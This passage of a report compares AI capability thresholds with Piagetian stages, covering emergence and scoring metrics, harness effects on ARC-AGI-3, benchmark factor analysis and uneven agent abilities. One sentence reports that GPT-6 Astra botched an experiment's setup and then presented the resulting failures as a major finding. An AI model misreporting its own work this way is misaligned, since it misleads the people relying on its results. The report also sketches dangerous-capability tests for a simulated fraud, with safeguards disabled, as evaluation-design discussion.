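Baherwani and colleagues also copied attention patterns, which determine which earlier words a model draws on, from the first checkpoint that had an ability into the checkpoint before it. Copying the patterns of up to 16 attention heads was enough to recover most of the improvement. In a simpler puzzle, where each answer depended on 3 of 16 earlier digits, models usually made no progress for long stretches and then improved sharply. When the researchers gave a model a strong hint about which digits to attend to, it learned smoothly and almost at once, so the abruptness came from the difficulty of finding those digits. Each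 of their language tests used a single example, however, and most of the checkpoints were 1,000 training steps apart, so the timing is approximate.

Some skills arrive at more consistent times than others. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), the copying mechanism described earlier formed at nearly the same time across three seeds, with a standard deviation of at most about 16% in each of six setups. Perhaps a mechanism that helps with so much ordinary text is bound to form, while success on a single example depends more on chance.

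Broad averages show little of this variation. *PolyPythias* (2025), a study of fifty training runs, found language modelling "largely stable" across seeds. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three models with 3 billion parameters averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of tests. But *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy "varies greatly" among eight models with 1.3 billion parameters, even when they are trained on the same data in the same order.

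Models trained from different random seeds seem to differ less as they get larger. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared such models' word predictions. The predictions became alike early in training and then moved sharply apart. Larger models slowly grew alike again, but smaller ones never did. So every large model may acquire a skill that splits small models into two clusters. Nobody knows how much models vary at the largest scales, because training runs there are too expensive for a company to repeat two hundred times.

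### Sorting different AI models into classes

Capability levels are supposed to sort different models from different companies, and we can't learn whether those models form groups by comparing seeds. Finding out would require applying latent class, saltus or taxometric methods to the scores of many separate models. No one appears to have published such an analysis. A public leaderboard would be a poor sample for one, even though its scores are already collected.

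The main problem is that models are related. Many are adapted from the same few base models, and even competing developers train on much of the same text with similar methods. Suppose a leaderboard lists 400 models in 20 families of 20, and scores within a family have a correlation of 0.8. By the usual formula for clustered samples, the 400 models give about as much information as 25 independent ones (400 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.8)). An analysis that treated all 400 as independent might find groups that are only model families.

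Leaderboards also tend to combine small free models with the best commercial ones and include few in between. Relying on them would repeat the mistake in the autism studies. Adding more leading models would make the problem worse, as adding diagnosed people did in the simulation by Toffalini and colleagues.

A useful sample would include many independently trained model families, with plenty of models of intermediate size, age and training. Every agent would have the same tools and time, and would attempt each task repeatedly, so that a 40% success rate would not be recorded as a failure. The tasks would vary in difficulty and be absent from the training data. Twenty near-copies of one task would produce two peaks in the scores however ability was spread among the agents, as the four balance-scale problems may have done.

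The researchers would also have to commit to a saltus-style prediction. For example, they might propose that agents at a higher level have learned to notice and undo their own mistakes. Tasks where an early mistake is easy to make should then become much easier for those agents than their scores on other tasks would suggest. If all the tasks become easier together, one continuous ability is enough to explain the results.

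The newest capability level would be the hardest to study this way. Toffalini and colleagues worry about studies with fewer than 60 members of the supposed category, and when a company first has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, that model may be its only member. Researchers could train several hundred small agents on deliberately varied data to get enough independent learners, with as many intermediate ones as they wanted. They would then have to show that a boundary found among small agents also exists among large ones.

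## Changing the scoring or the help given

If a jump in test scores disappears when testers mark the same answers differently, or give the same learner a little more help, then the jump came partly from how the learner was tested. Researchers have tried both changes with children and with AI models.

### Abilities that seem to come from nowhere

Language models generally improve predictably as developers make them larger and train them on more text. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) described exceptions, which they called emergent abilities. These are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so nobody could have predicted them by extending the trend. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) lists some of their examples, including arithmetic with several digits, unscrambling words and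 answering questions in Persian. On each task, models did no better than chance up to a certain size and then improved rapidly. Also in 2022, Ganguli and colleagues argued that dangerous abilities might appear just as suddenly.

The definition doesn't account for how the smaller models fail. Suppose the right answer to a sum is 7,421, and one model answers 12 while another answers 7,431. If testers accept only an exact match, both models score zero, although the second got three of the four digits right.

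Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo based their 2023 reply on cases like this. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their argument that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities", where a metric is a rule for turning answers into a score. When they replotted the results with continuous metrics, most of the jumps became smooth curves. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they accepted that some genuine discontinuities could exist.

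Multiple-choice tests have the same problem. A model that gives the right option a probability of 24% and a wrong one 26% gets no mark, but it gets a full mark if those two figures swap. The Brier score, a continuous alternative, adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. With the other two options at 25% each, the swap would improve the Brier score only from 0.77 to 0.73.

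### Twenty steps in a row

This problem is especially severe for agents because their tasks have many steps and one mistake can ruin the result. If a task needs 20 correct steps in a row, and the agent is equally likely to get each one right, its chance of finishing is the chance for one step raised to the 20th power.

| Reliability per step | Average number of steps right | Chance of getting all 20 right |
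|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 1% |
| 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 | 36% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% |

Raising the agent's accuracy on each step from 80% to 90% gives it two more correct steps on average, but raises its chance of finishing by only 11 percentage points. Going from 95% to 99% adds less than one correct step on average, but raises the chance of finishing by 46 points. Someone who saw only the last column might think the agent had acquired a new ability near the end.

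The arithmetic assumes that mistakes are independent and that the agent never corrects them. If an agent with 90% reliability per step learns to fix half of its mistakes, its reliability rises to 95% and its chance of finishing triples. Mistakes can also cluster in certain tasks. An agent that gets every step right in four tasks out of five, and every step wrong in the fifth, also averages 80% per step, but it finishes 80% of its tasks rather than the 1% expected if mistakes were independent. So testers can't calculate one column from the other without checking where the mistakes fall.

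The all-or-nothing score is still the right measure when harm requires the whole chain. A payment fraud that fails at step 19 takes no money. An agent whose success rate rises from 1% to 82% has become far more dangerous, even if it improved by making slightly fewer mistakes each month. Schaeffer and colleagues explained where such jumps come from, but the jumps still have the same consequences.

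The right all-or-nothing score also depends on how the harm would happen. If an attacker can try 100 times with the 80% agent, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one complete success is about 69%. If the agent can see that a step has failed and repeat it, it will complete all 20 steps in an average of about 25 step attempts. But if the first mistake alerts the bank, the 1% figure is about right.

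A developer therefore needs both scores. The whole-task score measures the danger more directly, but the score per step gives earlier warning because it rises while the whole-task score is still near zero. Some evidence suggests that finer scores help with forecasting. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes DataDecide, which compared 25 collections of training text to test whether small models could show which would be best for a larger one. When scores were based on the probabilities that models gave to answers, results on five well-known tests were more than 80% predictable using 0.01% of the larger model's compute. But choosing between collections of training text is easier than predicting when an agent will first complete a fraud.

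### Jumps that survive a smoother score

Some jumps do not go away. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues tested saved checkpoints on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. They used ordinary accuracy, the probability of the correct answer, and the Brier score. All three began to improve when the model's training loss fell below a certain point. (Training loss measures how badly a model predicts its training text.)

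Du and colleagues proposed defining emergence by loss instead of size, so that an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This comparison is fairer in one respect, because a small model trained for a long time can predict text as well as a large one trained briefly, and a graph arranged by size would put them far apart. But loss is less useful to a regulator, because companies train on different texts and their loss figures are not comparable.

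The result is also weaker evidence for stages than Du and colleagues' phrase "tipping point" suggests. A score that is flat and then starts to climb shows a bend, not a jump between two stable states. The bend might not even reflect a change in knowledge, because a model that had just learned to follow the multiple-choice format, like some of the copies that Zhao and colleagues retrained, would improve on all three of Du's metrics.

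Baherwani and colleagues found sharp rises in the probability of the correct token, both during training and between models of different sizes. A pass mark can't have caused these rises, because probability is a continuous score. But how sharp a rise in a continuous score looks can still depend on the scale used. If the probability of a right answer rose tenfold with each version of a model, from 0.001% to 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and finally nearly 100%, an ordinary graph would look almost flat and then leap, while a logarithmic graph would show a nearly straight line.

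Neither graph is the correct one, so we can't tell from a curve's steepness whether a change is discontinuous. Hysteresis would be better evidence because it shows up on either scale.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* instead looks for several continuous measures changing at once. In a small model, word length, vocabulary and two statistical measures all shifted abruptly at the same point in training. This is stronger evidence than a jump in one measure, but the measures aren't independent, because a model that starts producing real words will change its word lengths and its vocabulary together.

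Pass marks can create jumps in a curve, but a smooth curve can also mislead, because averaging over a whole test can hide jumps. Baherwani and colleagues discuss Michaud and colleagues' hypothesis that models learn many small skills abruptly and at different times. If a model learned 10,000 such skills, each contributing equally to its total improvement, its average loss would appear to fall smoothly.

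By late 2026 the two sides disagreed less than their slogans suggested. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of metric explains only some reported cases, since researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the losses on single examples and inside models. It leaves open which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in the mechanism. Even the real cases offer little support for general stages, because most involve a single task. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of this research, describes the improvements on benchmarks as "abrupt, task-specific".

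*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends testing a claimed emergence by changing the metric, the selection of test questions and the prompt, and by examining the mechanism. Most of the dispute has been about the metric. Changing the prompt raises a separate problem, because a prompt can include help with the task.

### Children with and without support

Much of the research on emergent abilities used few-shot prompting, which helps the model by including a few worked examples in the prompt. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an ability to do a task this way counts as emergent when models perform at chance up to a certain scale and well above chance after it. Lu and colleagues, whom *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* also quotes, argue that the supposed emergent abilities come from a combination of memory, knowledge of language and learning from the examples in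 the prompt. If they are right, larger models had largely become better at using the examples, rather than acquiring word unscrambling and Persian as separate new abilities.

Since the 1970s, Kurt Fischer and his colleagues had been studying how help changes children's performance. In one series of studies that Fischer and Bullock review, children between 1 and 12 used toys to act out stories about social roles, such as a doctor examining a patient. Easy stories involved one role, while harder ones required the child to understand that a man could be both a doctor and the father of his patient. Sometimes an experimenter showed the child a story for each level of difficulty and asked her to act it out. At other times the child played alone, or the experimenter asked her to make up the best story she could.

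On the easiest steps, nearly all the children did equally well with and without a story to copy. The difference began at a level children typically reach at about age 4, apparently because help makes little difference until a child is able to use it. From that level on, most children reached a higher step when they had a story to copy, and the gap grew as the steps got harder.

The gap can be as large as the distance between two of Piaget's stages. In a related study by Hand, children could show that they understood somebody can be nice and mean at the same time as early as 6 or 7, or as late as 10 to 12, depending on how much support they had. One younger girl, asked to retell a story in which a child was both at once, had the children be mean to each other, said "And a long time later", and then had them be nice.

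Fischer and Bullock think it is a mistake to ask when a child really acquires the idea, because a child has no true competence apart from particular conditions. "Competence varies with degree of support", they write. This changes Piaget's theory more than moving his ages up or down would, since it means that a child can be at two levels in the same week.

Fischer also thought that help changed the pattern of development. His 1998 article for teachers, ASCD's *Growth Cycles of Brain and Mind*, says that spurts appear only in children's best performance, which usually needs strong support from a teacher, tutor or text. Without support, he expected slow and steady improvement. One of his tables, reproduced in arbores.tech's *Cognitive development*, puts the first use of single abstract ideas at about age 10 with support and between 12 and 20 without it.

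King and Kitchener (2004), in *Reflective Judgment*, describe a 1993 test of the idea with older participants. The test examined how people reason about disputes that have no certain answer, such as how the Egyptians built the pyramids. King and Kitchener divide this reasoning into seven stages. At stage 1, people assume that knowledge is certain. At stage 4, they may say that neither side is better because nobody can prove either one. At stage 7, they compare the evidence and provisionally accept the most reasonable conclusion.

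Participants first had an ordinary interview without help. Then they read statements typical of stages 2 to 7, answered questions that directed them to the key points, and explained each statement in their own words. They also received two advanced statements about another dispute to think over. Two weeks later, they repeated the procedure.

Participants scored higher with support, but their age still limited how far they got, even after practice. The supported scores rose in spurts at stages 4 to 6, as Fischer had predicted.

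The two tests differed in task and marking as well as in the amount of help. In the interview, people had to produce their own argument, while in the supported test they only had to paraphrase one. Raters could give an interview answer up to three stages and combine them into a weighted score, but they marked each paraphrase as a "hit" or a "miss". As the 20-step example shows, all-or-nothing marking can make steady improvement look like a spurt. Some of the difference between spurts with help and smooth growth without it may therefore come from the scoring. A better test would mark both conditions the same way.

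Fischer did not consider the spurts to be stages. Even with the best support, he wrote, new abilities in a single area such as spatial reasoning arrive over several years, for example between ages 10 and 12. Understanding also drops quickly when the support is removed, which makes it hard to describe the level reached as a state of the child.

### The same model in two setups

Elicitation is the use of prompting, tools, training and computing budget to draw out a model's best performance. Testers can study its effect by giving the same trained network two different kinds of help and comparing the scores.

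One example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that give no instructions. An agent has to explore each game to work out its rules and goal, and then win. Its score depends partly on how many actions it uses compared with people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the official setup and 38.3% with two settings changed. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

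Both settings concerned memory. In the official setup, the harness (the software around the model) discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the game's record when the record got too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material instead of deleting it. On one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels in OpenAI's.

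ARC Prize, which runs the test, then ran OpenAI's next model both ways. In its "standard" harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The "provider adapter" harness keeps the model's reasoning and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before acting.

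| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Reasoning effort affected scores greatly with the standard harness but hardly at all with the other. Because the effect depends on the rest of the setup, testers can't measure it once and add it to any score. With the standard harness, a little reasoning even led to lower scores than none, though the cause isn't clear from the scores alone.

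More reasoning effort does not always cost more money. Maximum effort in the standard harness cost about $26,000, while no reasoning cost nearly $50,000. The highest-scoring run overall cost about $19,000. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that gains from extra reasoning time typically level off, so a developer who keeps adding time to a poor setup may wrongly conclude that the model has reached its limit.

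GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. GPT-6 Astra, two versions earlier, had already come within a tenth of a point of that in September, so the test could barely show whether the newer model was better. A generous setup can hide progress at the top of the scale, just as exact-match marking can hide it near zero.

Mixing scores from the two harnesses can make a real jump look even larger. *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September in the same column, but the first score comes from the standard harness and the second from the adapted one. GPT-6 Astra's score on the standard harness is 62.7%, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out. The rise from 7.8% to 62.7% in under two months is still remarkable, and ARC Prize calls the model a "step-function change". But more than a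 third of the apparent jump came from changing the harness.

OpenAI argues that tests always measure a model together with its settings, and that testers should use the settings its customers use. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard approach without special settings for each company makes comparisons fair. ARC Prize now publishes both standard and adapted scores because they serve different purposes. The standard score compares models under equal conditions, while the adapted score comes closer to what a model can do with the help its developer designed for it.

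OpenAI's side of this argument is stronger for decisions about safeguards, because an attacker has no reason to use a minimal setup. A test that leaves out memory or tools the attacker would have may place a dangerous model below a threshold.

Tools make it still harder to say what counts as "the model". ARC Prize also tried GPT-6 Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where the model could write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, it wrote programs to find its way, fight and predict the guards' patrols, and checked the predictions against what happened. ARC Prize says these results show the combined performance of the model and its tools. The human testers had no such tools, so comparing their results directly with the model's would be unfair.

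Another way to help a model is to train it further. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* describes 2024 research in which extra training on a task shifted the point at which smaller models began to show an ability. A model that seems to be below that point may need only a little more training to pass it.

### What a threshold has to specify

A capability level describes how a model performs under particular test conditions. "GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7%" is incomplete without those conditions, just as "water boils at 90 degrees" is incomplete without the altitude. Levels are not arbitrary, because anyone who tests under the same conditions can get roughly the same result. But if a threshold does not specify the conditions, two honest testers can disagree about whether the same model has crossed it.

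The invented promise about payment fraud, near the beginning of this report, had this fault. It applied if the agent could complete a fraud "without human help, in at least half of its test runs", but didn't specify what tools, memory or money the agent would have. A better version might read: "Our testers will turn off the agent's safeguards and train it not to refuse. They will give it a browser, a way to run programs, a memory that keeps its earlier reasoning, and up to $1,000 of computing per run. If it completes every step of a simulated fraud in at least 20 of 40 runs, we will apply the safeguards."

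Without a stated budget, a company could stop each run early and make the agent look less capable than it is. Without the rule about refusals, the test might measure the agent's willingness to do the task instead of its ability. If real attackers could make ten attempts unnoticed, the company should count a success in any of ten attempts. If they would have an expert beside them, the test should not require the agent to work without human help.

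The promise also needs a rule about when to test again, because an agent's score can change without a new model. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by changing two settings. If a company tested a model in March and gave it a better memory in June, the resulting agent could be at a different level without any further training.

Even a careful company will miss some ways to get better performance from its model, and customers may discover them after release. The safety margin has to allow for this as well as for the next model's improvements. In the 20-step task, an agent that finishes 20% of its runs gets about 92% of its steps right. If better software around the agent raised this to 97.5%, it would finish 60% of its runs. An agent that scored well below the 50% threshold in the company's tests could therefore pass it after release.

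## Whether different abilities rise together

Once a company has fixed its test conditions, it can measure how well an agent carries out a payment fraud. But it can say that the agent as a whole has reached level 3 only if the agent's other abilities rise along with that one. Otherwise the level is an average of abilities that change at different times, and is a poor guide to any particular danger. Psychologists had the same problem with children, even on tasks that seemed to need exactly the same reasoning.

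### One argument, learned four times

An experimenter shows a child two equal balls of clay and rolls one into a sausage. She can ask whether the sausage has as much clay as the ball, whether it weighs the same, and whether it would raise the water in a glass by the same amount. The same argument seems to answer all three questions, and the one about spread-out coins too: nobody added anything or took anything away. (For the water, a child must also know that rolling clay doesn't compress it, so that question is slightly harder than it looks.)

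Children apply the argument to some quantities years before others. By Piaget's approximate ages, they conserve number at about 6, the amount of clay (its mass) at 7 or 8, weight at 9 or 10, and volume at 11 or 12. A girl of 8 may explain that the sausage has as much clay because nobody took any away, then say that it weighs less because it is thinner. Piaget called this a horizontal décalage (French for "lag"), "horizontal" because the gaps fall within one stage. Here they span nearly all of the concrete operational stage.

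Piaget knew about these gaps and thought, roughly, that some materials resist reasoning more than others. But if the only evidence that weight resists reasoning more than amount does is that children master weight later, the explanation is circular in the way Brainerd criticized.

Other researchers found abilities much earlier than Piaget had. In the 1970s James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson repeated the number task with a "naughty" teddy bear that messed up one of the rows, seemingly by accident. Far more children aged 4 to 6 then said the number had not changed. Perhaps when an adult moves the counters on purpose and repeats her question, children think she wants a new answer. Toomela (2000), in *Stages of Mental Development*, cites later studies in which children between 3 and 7 worked out what someone else could see from another position and distinguished thoughts from physical objects.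 Psychologists had believed children under 7 could do neither.

Single abilities can change suddenly. Macmillan gives the example of three-month-olds, whose two-eyed depth perception goes from almost none to nearly an adult's level within a week or two. But sudden change across a broad range of tasks is rare, and children often reason at one of Piaget's stages on some tasks and at the next stage on others.

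### The defence of general stages

John Flavell, who had written the demanding definition of a stage in 1971, later thought that critics might have gone too far. Flavell (1982), in *On Cognitive Development*, accepted that a child's abilities can be uneven because many concepts develop independently and children differ in their talents and experience. But a child can process only so much information at a time, which limits how far any one ability can develop ahead of the others. He also expected a child's thinking to be more even in everyday life than in formal tests, and more even at the beginning and end of learning something than in the middle. He concluded that development "might appear more general-stage-like than many of us believed" if psychologists knew where to look.

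That is a suggestion about where to search, not a finding. It is also hard to disprove, because if a stage appears only in some children, areas and situations, many tests can fail to find it without ruling it out.

Toomela continued the search and defends general stages more firmly. He objects that researchers who simplify a task may change how children solve it. A child can add 3 and 4 on her fingers, but nobody can add billions that way, so success with small numbers doesn't show that she has the adult's method. He also thinks critics pay too much attention to age. If a child passes a task three years early, Piaget's timetable is wrong but his stages may still be right. Toomela says the stages would be refuted if someone solved tasks that depend on complex mental structures before tasks that depend on simpler ones.

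The finger example is a good reason not to conclude too much from simplified tasks. It does less to explain décalage, because the experimenter asks about the same piece of clay in nearly the same words. A defender can always say that weight must need a more complex structure than amount, but the theory should have predicted that.

Orlando Lourenço and Armando Machado replied to ten common criticisms of Piaget in 1996. On early competence, they argued that a young child can give the true answer without seeing that it has to be true, and that Piaget was interested in whether the child sees this necessity. On décalage, they argued that his structures describe a form of reasoning, and that he never claimed children would apply it to every kind of material at the same time. This may well be the fairer reading of Piaget, but it defends his theory by giving up concurrence, which an overall capability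 level would need.

Robbie Case and Kurt Fischer kept the idea of stages but argued that children progress through them separately in each area. Case proposed separate central structures for number, space and stories. At about 6, for example, children combine counting with their sense of more and less into something like a mental number line. In the 1990s he and Sharon Griffin taught this number line to young children from poor neighbourhoods, who then did better on number problems the lessons had not covered, such as telling the time. So one structure seemed to serve several tasks within the area of number.

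Fischer likewise thought that children build skills separately in each area, under a shared upper limit that rises with age. He thought they reach this limit only with good support, and that how close they get in any one area depends on practice and teaching. This claim is much weaker than Piaget's and more plausible.

### A general factor in benchmark scores

AI researchers have looked for something similar by comparing models, mostly with factor analysis. They use scores on many tests to look for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would account for the correlations between the scores. Psychologists have long known that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and call the common factor *g*, for general intelligence. As Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, "general intelligence" refers to these correlations, not to the number of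 abilities somebody has. A model could therefore have many abilities and still lack general intelligence in this sense.

Early results differed on how many factors underlie models' abilities. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that these factors were related, since comprehension correlated 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. Comprehension also correlated 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's size. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) reports one strong general factor, which accounted for 65.6% of the variance across 12 tests. That factor alone did not fit the scores well,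 and the analysis needed another for knowledge, reading and writing.

Studies with larger samples have tended to support the general factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor explains 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) covers 77 base models, which have not had the later training that turns models into assistants. The dimension that accounts for the most variation among them is a weighted average of all the tests, and the next two emphasise reasoning and programming.

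These percentages depend heavily on which tests are included. Scores on ten benchmarks that all reward expert knowledge and step-by-step reasoning will correlate, whatever else the models can or can't do. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflicting results partly to this, since factor analysis needs tests that cover most of the relevant abilities. Psychologists spent decades assembling such a set for people, but nobody has done that for AI.

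Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has gone furthest in studying the differences between models that general capability doesn't explain. It combines 39 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyzed the data behind the index to find the weighted sums of benchmarks that capture the most variance. The first sum captured about half. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so it amounts to a measure of general capability.

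The second was barely distinguishable from noise. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and doing office tasks but relatively poor at vision and the hardest mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the five highest scorers were all Anthropic's Claude models, while the five lowest were all OpenAI's.

A colleague had to point out the pattern before it made sense, and patterns that people name after the fact deserve some suspicion. This one does match what Anthropic was trying to build at the time. (Epoch AI also had to fill in missing scores from those of similar models, which probably makes the main dimension look a little stronger than it is.)

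Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general dimension. There may be one underlying ability, as a Piagetian account would require, so that improving it improves everything. Or the abilities may be unrelated, and developers pay to improve them all because customers want them all. Both explanations would produce much the same scores. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the second, and developers' spending on specialised training data as somewhat stronger evidence, though neither is decisive.

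### Why correlated scores can hide different timing

Even a very strong general factor would not show that abilities change at the same time. Suppose a company releases six models in a row, and they score as follows.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Model 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 10 | 50 | 55 | 60 | 65 | 70 |
| Biology | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 65 | 70 |

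Both scores rise with every model, so the two tests rank the models identically. The ordinary correlation between the scores is 0.70, and one dimension captures 85% of the variance when both are put on a common scale. An analyst could fairly report a strong general factor, even though the programming score jumped at the second model and the biology score at the fifth. A company that used programming scores to predict biology scores would have raised the alarm three models too early.

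Correlating the gains instead of the scores tests whether abilities rise at the same time. From one model to the next, programming scores rise by 40, 5, 5, 5 and 5 points, while biology scores rise by 5, 5, 5, 40 and 5. The correlation between these gains is −0.25.

In Epoch AI's data, the median rank correlation between benchmarks is 0.73, and it is nearly as high between benchmarks of different kinds (0.68) as between those of the same kind (0.79). But Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank alike on almost any benchmark, which is the same problem as Fischer's shoe-size example.

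A pattern found by comparing learners may also not hold for one learner over time. People who type fast tend to make fewer mistakes because they have had more practice, but any one of them who speeds up will make more. Peter Molenaar, who helped apply catastrophe theory to conservation, later criticized psychology in general on this point, arguing that a factor that describes how people differ need not describe how any one person changes. There is little direct evidence on AI models. In the one training run described earlier in which developers tracked several abilities, mathematics and coding improved at different times.

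### Uneven agents

Breaking up an overall score can show what it conceals. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapted tests of human intelligence to cover ten areas, each worth 10 points. A total of 100 means the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57.

The total doubled from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but the gains were uneven. GPT-5 gained 7 points for reasoning about unfamiliar problems and 6 each for mathematics and hearing. Its scores for speed and for retrieving what it had learned did not rise, and both models scored zero for storing new memories. Some of the gains also have little to do with development in Piaget's sense. For example, GPT-4 scored zero for hearing, but a company can add that ability by training a model on sound.

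In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to the equal weights. A system could score 90% for speed and zero for storing memories, and the speed would still add 9 points to a total that people read as general intelligence. He is right that the total is misleading, but different weights would only hide different gaps. The zero also depends on the setup, because software around a model can make up for some of what its memory lacks, as the puzzle games showed.

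By late 2026 the gaps were in different abilities. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) had Claude Fable 5.2 turn a tiny keyboard into a games console, which it did at the first attempt and without any public instructions. He also asked it to recreate a notoriously hard literature course taught by the poet W. H. Auden. The first version was accurate but dull, the second was childish, and the model did not identify either problem until he complained. He thinks the weaknesses now lie mainly in taste and judgement, which makes them harder to describe than simple errors, and presumably harder to test.

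Epoch AI tested agents on its own staff's work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, October 2026). The best two agents met 65% of the requirements that a human employee would have to meet, and did better on well-defined tasks such as coding than on open-ended ones. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as a major finding about the models.

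*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with six newer models. None met the employee standard, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led the Epoch Capabilities Index. A top overall score did not mean that an agent could do this kind of work.

The choice of tasks makes the agents look a little worse than they are. Before publishing the October results, Hong and her colleagues removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it. If researchers remove every task that agents master, the test will contain only tasks that agents can't do reliably, however much they improve.

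Results on paid freelance work are similar. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of projects in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis to a standard a client would accept. The best agent completed 2.5% when the test first came out. This is fast progress from a low base, and the same model does expert-level work in other areas.

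Smaller differences between areas may not mean much. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, and gives Fable 5.1 167 for software engineering. But sources differ by two points on Fable 5.1's overall score, which is 164 in Lee and 166 in Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), so gaps of two or three points are probably too small to build an argument on.

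### Simple abilities and complex ones

Abilities could rise at different times and still rise in a fixed order, as Piaget required. The order is informative only if the later ability does not include the earlier one by definition. For abilities that meet this condition, Toomela's test is whether models master complex ones without the simpler ones that should come first. If they do, they are not developing through Piaget's stages.

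In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) ran nearly this test on 230 models that accept pictures as well as text. They wrote 1,503 questions about 12 abilities and assigned each ability to one of Piaget's stages. For object permanence, which infants acquire, the task might be to locate a ball after a video shows someone hiding it under a cup and shuffling the cups. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the abilities.

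| Ability | Stage assigned | People | GPT-4o | o1 | QVQ-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | Sensorimotor | 88 | 53 | 57 | 53 |
| Conservation | Concrete operational | 89 | 70 | 78 | 81 |
| Seeing another's perspective | Concrete operational | 92 | 43 | 55 | 83 |
| Understanding intentions | Formal operational | 82 | 85 | 88 | 31 |
| Mechanical reasoning | Formal operational | 88 | 78 | 85 | 50 |
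| Tool use | Formal operational | 92 | 97 | 98 | 95 |

Across all the models, scores were lower on the early abilities than on the late ones. Several early abilities, including object permanence, correlated only weakly with the later ones they supposedly support. On seven of the nine early abilities, larger models improved on smaller ones by less than they did on the late abilities, and they were worse than smaller models at seeing another's perspective.

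This may not be the refutation of stages that Toomela described, although it looks like one. A model can answer a question about tools by recognising a familiar picture, without the reasoning that the question was meant to require. Li and colleagues checked for this by altering 45 of their questions to reverse the correct answer. Many models, including some of the largest, got the original right and the altered version wrong. So the high scores on "complex" abilities came partly from shortcuts the models had learned, much as a child might learn to say "the same" whenever an adult pours water.

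The order assigned to the abilities is also doubtful. Toddlers use spoons and notice what other people are trying to do, so it is odd to place tool use and understanding intentions in adolescence. If those abilities develop early, the models have not reversed the human order as clearly as the averages suggest.

The models also don't share the same order of abilities. GPT-4o and QVQ-72B have similar averages, but GPT-4o is good at intentions and poor at perspective, while QVQ-72B has the opposite profile. Li and colleagues say little about this. Several other open models have the same profile as QVQ-72B, which may mean that they were run or scored differently. If the profiles are real, they are evidence against any single order, whether Piaget's or a reversed one.

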